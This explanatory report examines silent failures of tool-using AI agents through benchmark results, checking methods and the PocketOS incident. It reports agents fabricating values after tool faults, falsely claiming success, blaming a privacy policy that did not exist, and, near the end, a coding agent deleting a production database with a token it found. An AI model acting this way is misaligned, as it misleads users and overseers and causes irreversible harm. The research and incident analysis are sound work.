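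The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file that it treated as a scratchpad. The surrounding program reserved that file for a special mode in which the model answered every message with a bare acknowledgement, which the program deleted before sending. The owner received no replies, although each component worked as designed. In the 60-day case, the Mac's security settings blocked both the backup and the tools for investigating it. Those tools returned empty output, which the diagnosis recorded as normal.

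A person found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output. The system had 4,286 automatic tests, but they found almost none. This is partly because Wu selected only silent failures, which excludes any fault that a test caught in time.

The audit of the system's other checks has the same selection problem, because any incident those checks had prevented would be missing from the sample. The checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of the 15 incidents and given partial warning of two, but this doesn't show that they were useless. Checks added afterwards would fully or largely prevent 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring. Twelve of the 15 involved something that nobody had thought to check, so running the existing checks more often would not have helped with those.

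The incidents come from one system with one unusually attentive owner, so the percentages may not apply anywhere else. Wu and Anthropic's model Claude classified the incidents without independent annotators, so there is no kappa score to measure whether other people would agree. Claude also drafted the paper. Others could reclassify the incidents from the public postmortems, but they would be relying on accounts that Claude helped write.

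### What happens when researchers break a tool

An experimenter can give several agents the same fault and compare their answers with the truth. For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford built 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Each task needed two to seven tool calls and could be solved another way if one tool failed. They injected nine kinds of fault, including timeouts, denied permissions and truncated results. Some faults cleared on half of the retries, and others never did. Four models made 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

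A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one. It marked an answer as fabricated if the agent gave a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
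| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Fabrication here includes plausible-looking sums of incomplete data. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", but the tool had returned only half the rows, and the correct total was $48,750. An ordinary arithmetic error would also count as fabrication.

Agents fabricated answers most often when a tool returned truncated data. They did so in 38.3% of those runs, compared with 15.3% of runs where the operating system denied permission. After a denial, the agent honestly reported failure in 78.1% of runs. The 38.3% figure is probably too low, because truncation changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was applied (some results had only one row to begin with).

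To test whether the result's content mattered, the researchers changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with an explicit denial, but the smallest Llama model's rate fell only from 37% to 33%, so an explicit denial does not prevent fabrication in every agent.

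Kaynar and colleagues found that fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%. This only loosely supports their conclusion that the type of fault matters more than the model, because most of the variance came from other things, such as the task and chance.

Agents seem more likely to fabricate an answer when they accept a bad result early than when they are running out of steps after several failed retries. When a fault never cleared, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, apparently because they took the first result as valid. Removing the written reasoning before each action raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, perhaps because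 the model no longer had a chance to mention that a result looked incomplete.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied how a tool's error status affects whether a model reports the failure honestly. They forced a model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, to call a tool that never returned a usable answer. The tool returned either an error status or "ok" with a missing, stale, corrupted or hidden value. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value the result could not support or gave a false reason for withholding one. With an error status and a typical business prompt, none of the responses were dishonest. With "ok", the rate averaged 19% across six kinds of bad result and reached 45.3% when the tool replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

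The model therefore needs very little help to report a failure correctly, but developers don't always provide it. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

Older models performed worse in a similar test, although part of the difference depends on what counts as an error. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3 models tool results that were empty, malformed or cut short, always with a success status. In 56.6% of 396 valid runs, the agents treated the result as real data. This figure includes runs in which the tool returned an empty list and the agent replied that the user had no profile. But a working database also returns an empty list when it has no matching record, so one could reasonably call some of these replies correct.

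After Singh added an instruction to protect privacy, the share of responses that blamed a non-existent policy rose from 0.25% to 3.95%. At the shop, a customer who reads that privacy rules prevent the agent from opening her order would have no reason to suspect that the database is down.

Some researchers treat these failures as deception. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), a benchmark of 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, defines its subject as agents that conceal their failures. The mug refund doesn't fit that definition, because nothing in the model's context indicated that the refund had failed.

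### Skipped, ignored and invented results

An agent can also give a false report when its tools work perfectly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates three ways this can happen. Each of its 750 tasks requires a tool, which always returns a usable result. The result deliberately differs from the answer a model is likely to remember, so it is possible to tell whether the model used the result.

| Failure | What the trace contains | At the shop | Range across 19 models |
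|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping the tool | No valid call | The agent quotes the returns policy without calling `read_policy` | 11.8% to 28.5% |
| Ignoring the result | A call, but an answer that does not use what it returned | `read_policy` returns a 14-day limit and the agent tells the customer 30 days | 0.7% to 30.4% |
| Inventing output | A call, and an answer with added details | The agent adds a refund reference that no tool returned | 0.1% to 2.4% |

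The final answer alone may not show which of these happened. Soni reports separately on two other models that made no valid calls on these tasks. Some of their answers still named a tool as the source and gave plausible values. Soni counts these as skipped tools because the trace contains no call, but for one of the two models, the software that reads the model's output may have lost some calls.

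The two failures also need different repairs. A program can prevent the first by withholding the answer until `read_policy` has run. In the second, the call did run, so the program has to compare the answer with the result.

Skipping was the most common failure for every model except the smallest Llama, which ignored the result more often. Invented output was much rarer than in the fault experiments, but Soni's tools always returned what the model needed, so it had no missing information to make up. The rates for ignored results may be higher than in ordinary work, where the model's remembered answer is often the same as the tool's. Each task is a single request, so the benchmark cannot measure how an early mistake affects later steps.

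### Checking the system, the answer and the alarms

The most direct way to check an action is to look at the system afterwards. When the agent reports a refund, the program can query the payment service and compare the amount with the order. It should make a fresh request, since the receipt in the trace may cover only one of three payments, as it did for the £120 refund. For the mugs, it also has to fetch the order again and confirm that the reply is complete, because comparing the £24 payment with the same truncated order would not reveal the error.

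*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final database in 9,876 runs on *τ²-bench*. The agent claimed success at the end of 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs. In telecom, where the simulated customer can also inspect the system, it did so in 3% of failed runs. That difference fits the idea that a second observer helps, but telecom was the only domain with one, and its tasks differ in other ways.

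False claims of success were hard to detect by reading the conversation instead of checking the database. Advani asked five language models to tell false claims from true ones. The best score was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the models the full task description did not improve it. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. When each method could flag 10% of runs for review, a simple text classifier found 72% of the false successes, while the best language model found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so a person would still have to check the database.

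Checking the system cannot catch false information that leaves no record there, such as a misstated returns policy. To catch these errors, a team can record the source of each claim. Every amount, date and rule in the agent's message should match a specific tool result in the trace, and the program can reject a message containing an amount that is neither in the tool results nor a sum of amounts in them.

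Kaynar and colleagues tested a version of this check together with a second, stronger model that monitored the run after an error appeared. Code checked whether the answer's main values appeared in the tool results and recomputed simple totals. If the answer failed, the agent could revise it once. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

On truncated results, however, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The second model never intervened in 224 of those 324 runs, because no error had appeared. The code check has the same weakness. The £24 refund would pass it, because the three prices are in the trace and add up to £24.

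Tracing a claim to its source therefore helps only if somebody also checks the source. `find_order` could return the number of items in the order along with the items, and the program could treat a mismatch as an error. `read_policy` could return the date the policy took effect. The model would then receive a missing field or an old date as a marked failure, and the results of Sethi and colleagues suggest it would usually report that failure honestly. They propose this approach but did not test it.

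In one test, the model had to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a separate line before its answer, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced them only to 6.54%. A program can read the status line and send failed cases to a clerk. But every tool result in the benchmark was unusable, so the test doesn't show how often the instruction makes a model reject good data. The model might also write "OK" for a truncated order that looks complete.

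General appeals to honesty seem to help less. When Kaynar and colleagues told their agents never to state a value that no tool had returned, fabrication fell to 13.7% overall but did not fall on truncated results. An agent can follow that instruction and still wrongly refund three mugs, because the instruction doesn't require it to check whether a result is complete.

The remaining check is to deliberately break the tools on a copy of the system. A team can make `find_order` omit half an order, load last year's policy, or return an error page with a success status. For each fault, the team should record whether the agent noticed, whether an alarm went off, and what the customer would have read. Some faults should return an "ok" status, because agents that handle timeouts well may still accept a truncated order.

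Introducing faults on purpose also tests whether checks work. When Wu introduced a violation that a new check should have caught, the check passed. The investigation found that 67 existing checks had been running empty commands for months and reporting success each time.

### Why reported failure rates are usually too low

A failure enters the shop's statistics only if a customer, a clerk or an alarm notices it. Suppose the shop detects a share *d* of its failures and never counts a good run as one. The earlier formula for an imperfect grader then reduces to:

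reported failure rate = p × d

The reported rate is then a lower bound on the true rate, *p*, because *d*, the share of failures detected, cannot exceed 1. If the shop reports a 2% failure rate and detects 40% of its failures, the true rate is 5%.

In Advani's runs, agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 times (17.5%) and clearly claimed success in 616 of those failures. Someone who believed those claims would count at most 1,114 failures, or 11.3% of runs.

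Counting only honest failures can change which agent appears better. In the fault experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, 18.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs ended in an honest failure, compared with 26.9% of DeepSeek-V4's, so a company that counted only those would choose Haiku. With fabricated answers included, the failure rate was 37.1% for Haiku and 32.4% for DeepSeek.

Checking a random sample of runs doesn't depend on complaints or alarms, but a reviewer who reads only the trace will still mark the £24 refund as correct.

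Recent figures are especially likely to be too low, because some failures have not been discovered yet. If the shop counts September's failures on 1 October, then discovers in November that its policy page had been out of date since mid-September, it has to revise the September figure upwards. Wu's study also misses undiscovered failures, since it includes only those that somebody had found and finished investigating.

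Fault injection can roughly estimate *d*. Suppose that, on a copy of its system, the shop introduces 50 faults that make the agent fail, and its normal monitoring catches 20. The estimate of *d* is then 40%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 55%, so a reported rate of 2% would imply a true rate between about 3.6% and 7.6%. The copy has no customers to complain, which biases the estimate of *d* downward, but the engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of, which probably biases it upward.

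## Testing whether the choice among tools is the cause

An agent can call the wrong tool even when every tool works correctly. For example, the refund agent might give store credit to a customer who was entitled to her money back, and `issue_credit` would still return a genuine receipt. The model may have chosen wrongly because it had too many tools to choose from. Researchers usually test this explanation by lengthening the tool list and counting how many more tasks fail. But a longer list changes several things at once, and an agent with a long list also makes mistakes unrelated to the list's length.

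### Four mistakes in calling a tool

| Mistake | At the shop | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent calls `issue_credit` for a customer who should get her money back | A narrower tool set or clearer definitions |
| Right tool, wrong parameters | It calls `issue_refund` for order 4417 instead of 4471 | A comparison of the call with the customer's message |
| Needless call | It issues a refund to a customer who only asked when her parcel would arrive | A rule on when the agent may use the tool |
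| Wrong order | It pays the refund before it reads the policy | Withholding `issue_refund` until `read_policy` has run |

Only some of these four mistakes depend on the length of the tool list, so an investigator who groups them all together as "tool misuse" will overestimate how much a shorter list can help.

Choosing the wrong tool can be the most common of these mistakes without being the most damaging. In *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025), it accounted for between 76% (GPT-4o) and 96% (DeepSeek-R1) of each model's errors across ten models. Nearly all the other errors involved parameters. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that most agents soon noticed they had picked the wrong tool and chose another, but they tended to trust the result of a call with wrong parameters and went on to fail the task.

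This difference makes sense for lookups. If the agent queries a shipping tool about the returns policy, the reply obviously doesn't fit the question, whereas order 4417 looks like any other order. The difference is less reassuring for tools that change something, because the agent may notice the mistaken store credit only after the customer has spent it.

Both papers tested models that are now old. Albayaydh and colleagues say agents have credibly improved at choosing a tool for a single request. Performance still falls considerably when the agent must keep track of a situation over several turns or decide whether to call a tool at all.

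Wrong parameters also come in several forms. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, distinguish five:

- The model leaves out information that the tool needs, such as the refund amount.
- It adds a restriction nobody asked for, such as searching only last month's orders.
- It invents a parameter name, such as `order_ref` where the tool expects `order_number`.
- It supplies a value that departs from the task, such as another customer's order number.
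- It uses the wrong format, such as "forty pounds" where the tool expects a number.

An invented name usually produces an error message, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. The unrequested restriction and the other customer's order number usually produce no error, so they are more likely to cause a silent failure.

Xiong and colleagues also altered the agent's inputs to find the source of these errors, using older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo. The parameters GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied departed from the task in about 58% of cases when a value was removed from the user's request, 46% when the tool's documentation gave a wrong data type, and about 19% when only the naming style in tool results changed. Some bad calls therefore begin with an incomplete request or a faulty tool definition. For example, if a customer forgets her order number, the model may fill in a plausible one instead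 of asking her for it, and she may receive somebody else's refund.

### Why a longer list can hurt

Every tool on the list adds its definition to the model's context. A set of 58 tools described by Anthropic took up about 55,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 950 per tool, before the agent had read any requests. The more than 300 tools in the ComplexMCP benchmark took up only about 30,000, or fewer than 100 per tool. The number of tools is therefore a poor guide to how much text they add.

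Two tools can also have overlapping descriptions, as the refund and store-credit tools might, or the same name. If the order system and the help pages each offer a tool called `search`, an agent connected to both needs another way to tell them apart. Engineers call it tool-space interference when tools that work well separately make an agent perform worse together. This is easy to miss because each tool passes its own tests.

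The remedy depends on why a long tool list hurts performance. If the model has too much text to read, shorter definitions should help even when the number of tools stays the same. If two tools are nearly identical, removing one of them may help more than removing ten unrelated ones. Most experiments vary only the number of tools, so they can show that a long list hurts performance but not why.

### Four experiments with more tools

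*The Over-Tooled Agent Problem*, on tianpan.co, reports figures from RAG-MCP, a tool-retrieval method that Gan and Sun published in 2025. An agent picked the right tool 13.62% of the time when it had a large set of tools in view, and about 43% of the time with retrieval.

That is a large improvement, but the agent still picked wrongly in 57% of cases, so retrieval removed only about a third of the wrong picks. Retrieval also took over part of the choice from the model. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), RAG-MCP compares the request with each tool server's documentation, selects the most similar server, and shows the model all of that server's tools. The remaining errors could come from selecting the wrong server or from picking the wrong tool on the right server. These figures come from a benchmark and measure picks, not failed runs, so they don't establish the blog post's claim that long tool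 lists are "quietly wrecking production AI systems at scale".

Another popular claim is that success on a calendar test fell from 43% to 2% when the number of tools rose from 4 to 51. It probably comes from *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (2025), a test by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. GPT-4o passed 2% of its runs in that test when it had seven "domains", or areas of responsibility. Each domain came with its own tools and its own written instructions, which LangChain added to the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more tools from the effect of more instructions.

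The calendar tasks were a weak test of tool choice. They required an average of 1.4 tool calls, and LangChain says they mainly involved passing the right arguments and following specific instructions. To pass, an agent had to make exactly the expected calls and then write an email that met a list of criteria. Llama 3.3 70B failed every run, even with the calendar domain alone, because it never called the tool for sending the email. OpenAI's o1 passed 71% of runs with that domain and stayed stable as LangChain added more domains. GPT-4o's 2% is about two successful runs out of 90, since there were 30 tasks with three attempts at each.

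A better design would have four versions of the agent: the original, one with extra instructions, one with extra tools, and one with both. If the success rate fell only in the two versions with extra tools, the tools would be the cause.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the tool list. The researchers automatically converted an existing collection of questions paired with database queries into 4,450 functions and 830 test questions. An agent could answer each question with either of two separate sets of functions. In one experiment, the model received all the functions it needed plus a varying number of irrelevant ones. The researchers then sorted the failures of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now several generations old, and classed a run as an identification failure if the agent never used the correct tool although it was available.

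Identification failures rose from 32.7% of all failures with three tools to 54.8% with 27 and 54.9% with 81. The total number of failures also grew, so these percentages understate the increase in identification failures. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of runs.

| Tools shown | Failed runs | Never used the correct tool | Combined tools wrongly | Could not get the correct tool to work |
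|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 211 | 69 | 34 | 108 |
| 9 | 332 | 152 | 79 | 101 |
| 27 | 451 | 247 | 76 | 128 |
| 81 | 510 | 280 | 79 | 151 |

Increasing the number of tools from three to 81 added 299 failures, of which 211 (71%) were identification failures. This experiment gives the clearest evidence of the four that a longer list can make a model overlook the right tool.

In the first row, the list held three tools and no irrelevant functions, yet 69 runs still ended without the agent using the correct function. A long list can't explain those runs. Attributing all 280 identification failures at 81 tools to the length of the list would therefore overestimate its effect by about a third.

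Newer models seem to handle long tool lists better. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 47 tasks in simulated applications for shopping, messaging, share trading and similar work. For four models, they varied the number of irrelevant tools from none to the full set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse once the list exceeded 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected.

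Gemini 3 Flash still completed only 55% of the tasks with the full list, while people using the same tools completed 94%. If irrelevant tools hardly affected its score, most of its failures must have had another cause. The most common problem Li and colleagues found was that agents assumed they were starting from a clean state. In one task, the shopping cart already contained a banana. The agent had the right tools for adding items and paying, but it didn't make the call that would have revealed the banana, so it bought the banana along with the requested items.

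Agents also gave up after temporary errors, which is hard to explain by confusion among tools. GPT-5.1 completed 19% of the tasks and averaged 2.6 successful calls per task, compared with 10.2 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The newest models in ComplexMCP date from 2025, and companies have since released several generations of successors. A drop in GPT-4o's score with a long list of tools is therefore weak evidence that a 2026 agent fails for the same reason.

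### How selective is a list of 58 tools?

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, offer a mathematical argument against showing a model every tool. They ask how much better a list is than one drawn at random. Suppose an agent has *N* tools, *R* of them suit the task, and the list shows *K*. The list counts as a success if it contains at least one suitable tool. A random list succeeds with probability:

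P(random) = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

The fraction is the chance that all *K* tools on a random list are unsuitable. The selectivity of an actual list, measured in bits, is then:

selectivity = log₂(P(observed) / P(random))

Each extra bit means the list is twice as good relative to chance. For Anthropic's 58 tools, Repantis and colleagues assume that four suit a typical task. Even if the retriever never misses (P(observed) = 1), selectivity disappears as the list grows.

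| Tools shown | Chance that a random list contains a suitable tool | Highest possible selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits |

Repantis and colleagues also give a quick test, λ = K × R / N, where λ is the expected number of suitable tools on a random list. When λ reaches 3 to 5, a random list nearly always contains a suitable tool. They call this range the collapse zone and say it explains why agents struggle to select tools. Showing all 58 tools gives a λ of 4.

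The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support that explanation. "Success" here means that a suitable tool is on the list, and the formula doesn't include which tool the model picks. A complete list always has zero selectivity, because nobody has selected anything yet. The refund agent's original list of four tools also scores zero, even if the agent picks correctly every time.

The same formula can be applied to the single tool the model picks to measure the model's choice. A random pick from the 58 tools would be suitable 4 times in 58, or 6.9% of the time. If the model picks a suitable tool 98% of the time, its selectivity is log₂(0.98 / 0.069), or about 3.8 bits. All of this selectivity comes from the model, since the list does not narrow the choice. An experiment is needed to find out how often the model actually picks a suitable tool.

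Repantis and colleagues ran an experiment with documents instead of tools. They gave a language model either 10 or 100 retrieved newsgroup messages and asked it to classify a query. With 100 messages instead of 10, accuracy fell from 66% to 50% with one retrieval method and from 68% to 58% with another. The longer list was less selective, but it also contained ten times as much text, so the result doesn't show which caused the drop. The researchers leave tests with agents to future work.

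The formula is still useful for judging a retriever. If a shop retrieves 20 of its 58 tools and reports that a suitable one appears 90% of the time, a random list of 20 would do almost as well.

### Retrieving tools

A retriever compares the customer's request with the tool descriptions and shows the model only the closest matches. This shortens the list, but the model can't pick a tool that the retriever has left out. If one particular tool is right for the request:

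P(right pick) = P(tool is on the list) × P(model picks it from the list)

*Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a hit rate of 97.1% for a retriever that returned three tools out of 121. Suppose a model picks correctly 90% of the time from the full list and 98% from the short one. With retrieval, it would pick correctly 0.971 × 0.98, or 95%, of the time, which is a clear improvement. But a model that already picks correctly 98% of the time from the full list can only get worse, because the right tool is missing from the short list in 2.9% of cases. As models get better at handling long lists, retrieval has to become more accurate just to avoid doing harm. (It may still be worth using to save money. The retriever in this study cut the text spent on tool definitions by 99.6%.)

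The problem grows when a task needs several tools. If a task needs ten tools and the retriever has an independent 97.1% chance of finding each, it finds all ten about 75% of the time.

In ComplexMCP, agents did much worse with retrieval than with the full list of tools. Li and colleagues tested two kinds of retrieval. One fetched a fixed number of tools at the start, and the other let the model search for tools as it worked.

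| Tools available to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| 30 retrieved at the start | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| 60 retrieved at the start | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Model searches as it works | 36.9% | 25.5% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the retriever missed tools that the request didn't mention. To send a message in their chat application, an agent may first have to find the recipient's ID, unblock the contact and get permission. None of those steps resembles the words "send a message". The hardest tasks also need more than 30 different tools, so a list of 30 can't contain them all. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 6.5 failed calls per task with 30 retrieved tools and 0.7 with the full list. Someone reading those traces could easily conclude that the model was bad at calling tools, when the tools it needed were missing from its list.

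The researchers used one fairly small model to match requests with tools, and a better retriever might narrow the gap. Still, the result shows that a shorter list of tools can make a capable agent fail more often.

*Hell or High Water* also includes a version in which agents search for functions among all 4,450. In 53% to 66% of failures, depending on the model, the correct function never appeared in the search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never used it. Choosing better from the results could not have prevented the first group of failures, because either the agent wrote a poor query or the search tool returned poor matches.

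Wang and colleagues built the benchmark to study recovery, so they could disable the first function an agent tried and force it to find another solution. The failure counts for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o match the runs in which they did this, so the percentages above don't describe ordinary requests. Gemini answered 71% of questions correctly when the functions worked and 41% when the first one was disabled. Many of the missed searches therefore happened while the agent was looking for another solution.

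### Grouping tools and fixing the order

A developer can divide the tools among several specialist agents instead of retrieving them individually. A coordinating agent then sends refund requests to a specialist with the refund tools and delivery questions to another. The website tianpan.co recommends five to ten tools for each specialist but gives no measurements of how well this works.

Grouping tools makes each list shorter but adds a new choice, because the coordinator has to pick a specialist. If it picks the wrong one, the right tool is unavailable, just as it is after a failed retrieval. Requests that cross domains are also difficult, such as when a customer wants a refund for a kettle and a new delivery address for the mugs in the same order. LangChain tested only tasks that each belonged to a single domain and left requests that cross domains to later tests.

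A fixed workflow goes further by using code to set the next step, as most of the deployed systems that Pan and colleagues studied do. At the shop, it would prevent a refund before the policy check. It can also handle hidden prerequisites like those in ComplexMCP, since a developer who knows that a message needs a recipient ID can add code to get the ID first.

The workflow does nothing about a wrong order number, and the agent can still choose wrongly if it has to pick between `issue_refund` and `issue_credit` at the last stage. The workflow also serves only the requests its developer anticipated, so a fair test would include unusual requests and count the ones it can't handle as failures.

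The experiments don't support one limit on the number of tools for all agents, though published advice often gives one. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises that tool choice worsens beyond 10 to 15 tools, and tianpan.co puts the safe range at roughly 10 to 20 without giving data for it. In the experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash already failed more often with nine tools than with three, while Gemini 3 Flash did only slightly worse with more than 300. The length of the definitions and the similarity of the tools probably matter as well. A shop can find its own limit by replaying past requests with lists of different lengths, keeping the instructions the same.

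### From a wrong call to a wrong answer

Even rare mistakes add up over a long run. Suppose an agent picks the right tool 98% of the time and makes ten calls per run. If its picks are independent, it will pick at least one wrong tool in 18% of runs (1 − 0.98^10). To get that down to 1%, it would have to pick the right tool 99.9% of the time.

An agent can notice a wrong pick and correct it, so the 18% is not a failure rate. Estimating how many runs fail because of wrong picks also requires knowing how often such a mistake reaches the final answer. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured this for wrong parameters. He ran each task twice with the same model. In one run, he intercepted the first tool call and replaced one value with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The agent then received the weather for Manchester and carried on.

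Seven models completed 1,085 such pairs on simulated tools for weather, calendars and medical records. The error rate rose from 52.4% without interference to 74.5% with the altered value. Of the 516 tasks that agents solved without interference, they failed 286 (55%) with the altered value. When only runs in which the altered call executed and no call was malformed are counted, they failed 186 of 277 (67%). In more than half of the 286 failures, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

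Some of those tasks would have failed on a second attempt anyway. In 47 pairs, the agent failed without interference and succeeded with it, and it is very unlikely that the wrong data helped. Two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini also received different verdicts on about 15% of tasks. The 55% is therefore probably a somewhat high estimate of the damage done by the altered value alone.

The results also depend on the set-up. Gurram's program didn't show the models the tools' parameter lists, which led them to make more malformed calls. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely called a tool, which is why the altered values seemed to have almost no effect on it. The models are also old, and the tools were simulated.

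An earlier version of this work, AgentProp-Bench, gave a probability of about 0.62 that a wrong parameter leads to a wrong answer. Gurram has withdrawn that figure because the scoring partly assumed the failures it was supposed to measure. He now uses code to compare each run with the correct tool results. By this method, errors increased by 22 percentage points, compared with only 2.5 on the same pairs when three language models judged the answers. The models had compared the answers with descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which don't contain the right temperature.

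Checking the format of a call doesn't catch this kind of mistake. A monitor that looked for malformed calls and tool errors reacted in 3.2% of runs with an altered value and 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without one. The shop would do better to compare the order number in the call with the one in the customer's message.

An average such as 55% also mixes runs where the agent could have discovered the mistake with runs where it couldn't. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for all tests that inject faults. Suppose the refund agent looks up order 4417 by mistake. In one run, the customer's next message mentions her kettle, and the agent can see that order 4417 is for a lamp. In another, she only writes "yes, please". If both runs end in a refund for the lamp, they count as the same failure, although the agent ignored evidence of the mistake only in the first.

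Combining Gurram's result with the earlier estimate gives a rough idea of how many runs fail because the agent chose the wrong tool. If wrong choices did as much damage as his altered values, 55% to 67% of the runs containing a wrong choice would fail, or about 10% to 12% of runs that would otherwise succeed. But the agents in *More Vulnerable than You Think* corrected wrong tools more readily than wrong parameters. If an agent corrected four out of five wrong choices, fewer than 4% of otherwise successful runs would fail. The range is wide because nobody has measured, for the same agent, both how often it chooses the wrong tool and how often that makes the run fail.

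### What a production share would require

To say what share of an agent's production failures come from its choice of tools, a team would have to find the failed runs that a better choice would have saved. The experiments above start from tasks that researchers wrote and tool lists that they lengthened on purpose. Several pieces of information about live agents are missing:

- how many tools deployed agents have in view at each step, and how long and how similar the definitions are;
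- how often current models pick the wrong tool on real requests when the right one is on the list;
- how often the agent corrects the mistake before it affects the customer;
- how many of the remaining failures would disappear with a narrower list, and how many new ones the narrower list would cause.

A company could collect this data for its own agent. Suppose it reviews 1,000 randomly chosen runs and finds 50 failures, and in ten of those the agent picked the wrong tool when the right one was on the list. The company replays each of the ten from the step before the wrong pick, several times with the full list and several times with a narrower one. If the success rate rises from 20% with the full list to 70% with the narrower one, narrowing the list would prevent about five of the ten failures, or 10% of all 50. The company would also have to replay some successful runs with the narrower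 list, because it may lack a tool those runs needed.

Even then the estimate would be rough. With wrong picks in ten of 50 failures, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 11% to 33%, and the replays add further uncertainty. The result would also apply only to one shop's tools, requests and model.

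## Testing whether permissions are the cause

An agent's wrong call does harm only if its credentials let the call through, so reports about deleted databases often conclude that the agent had too much access. To test that conclusion, an investigator can change one thing at a time and ask whether the harm would still have happened. Five changes are worth considering:

- fewer tools;
- narrower credentials, which allow only the operations and data that the job needs;
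- an enforced confirmation, which the agent cannot complete by itself;
- backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach;
- a better decision by the model, with everything else unchanged.

A team can run this test on its own agent by replaying the failed run on a copy of the system, with the current credentials and then with narrower ones. Outsiders have no such copy, so they have to rely on public accounts, which mostly come from people with a stake in who gets the blame.

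### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day:

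1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, the key that a program presents to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
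4. From the command line, it sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's API carried out the request immediately.
5. The volume held the production data. The backups that PocketOS had relied on disappeared along with it.

The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

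Railway agrees about the request and the token, but its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's first post on three points.

| Question | Crane, 25 April | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token has full authority | Yes, but this one covered the whole account |
| What happened to the backups? | They were on the deleted volume | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway had other copies off-site |
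| How much data came back? | Only data at least three months old | All of it |

Abdelwahab and Crane may both be partly right on the first point. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and a project token can cover a single environment. These options limit where a token works, but Crane wanted to limit which operations it allows, so that a key for changing domains could not delete storage. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token for the production environment might still have let the agent delete the production volume. The finer permissions Abdelwahab mentions are for outside applications that act on a user's behalf. He also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and made the broadest access the easiest to get.

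Cursor's side is harder to assess. Crane points to Cursor's advertised protections against destructive commands and lists earlier user complaints. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but its article, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), includes no reply from either.

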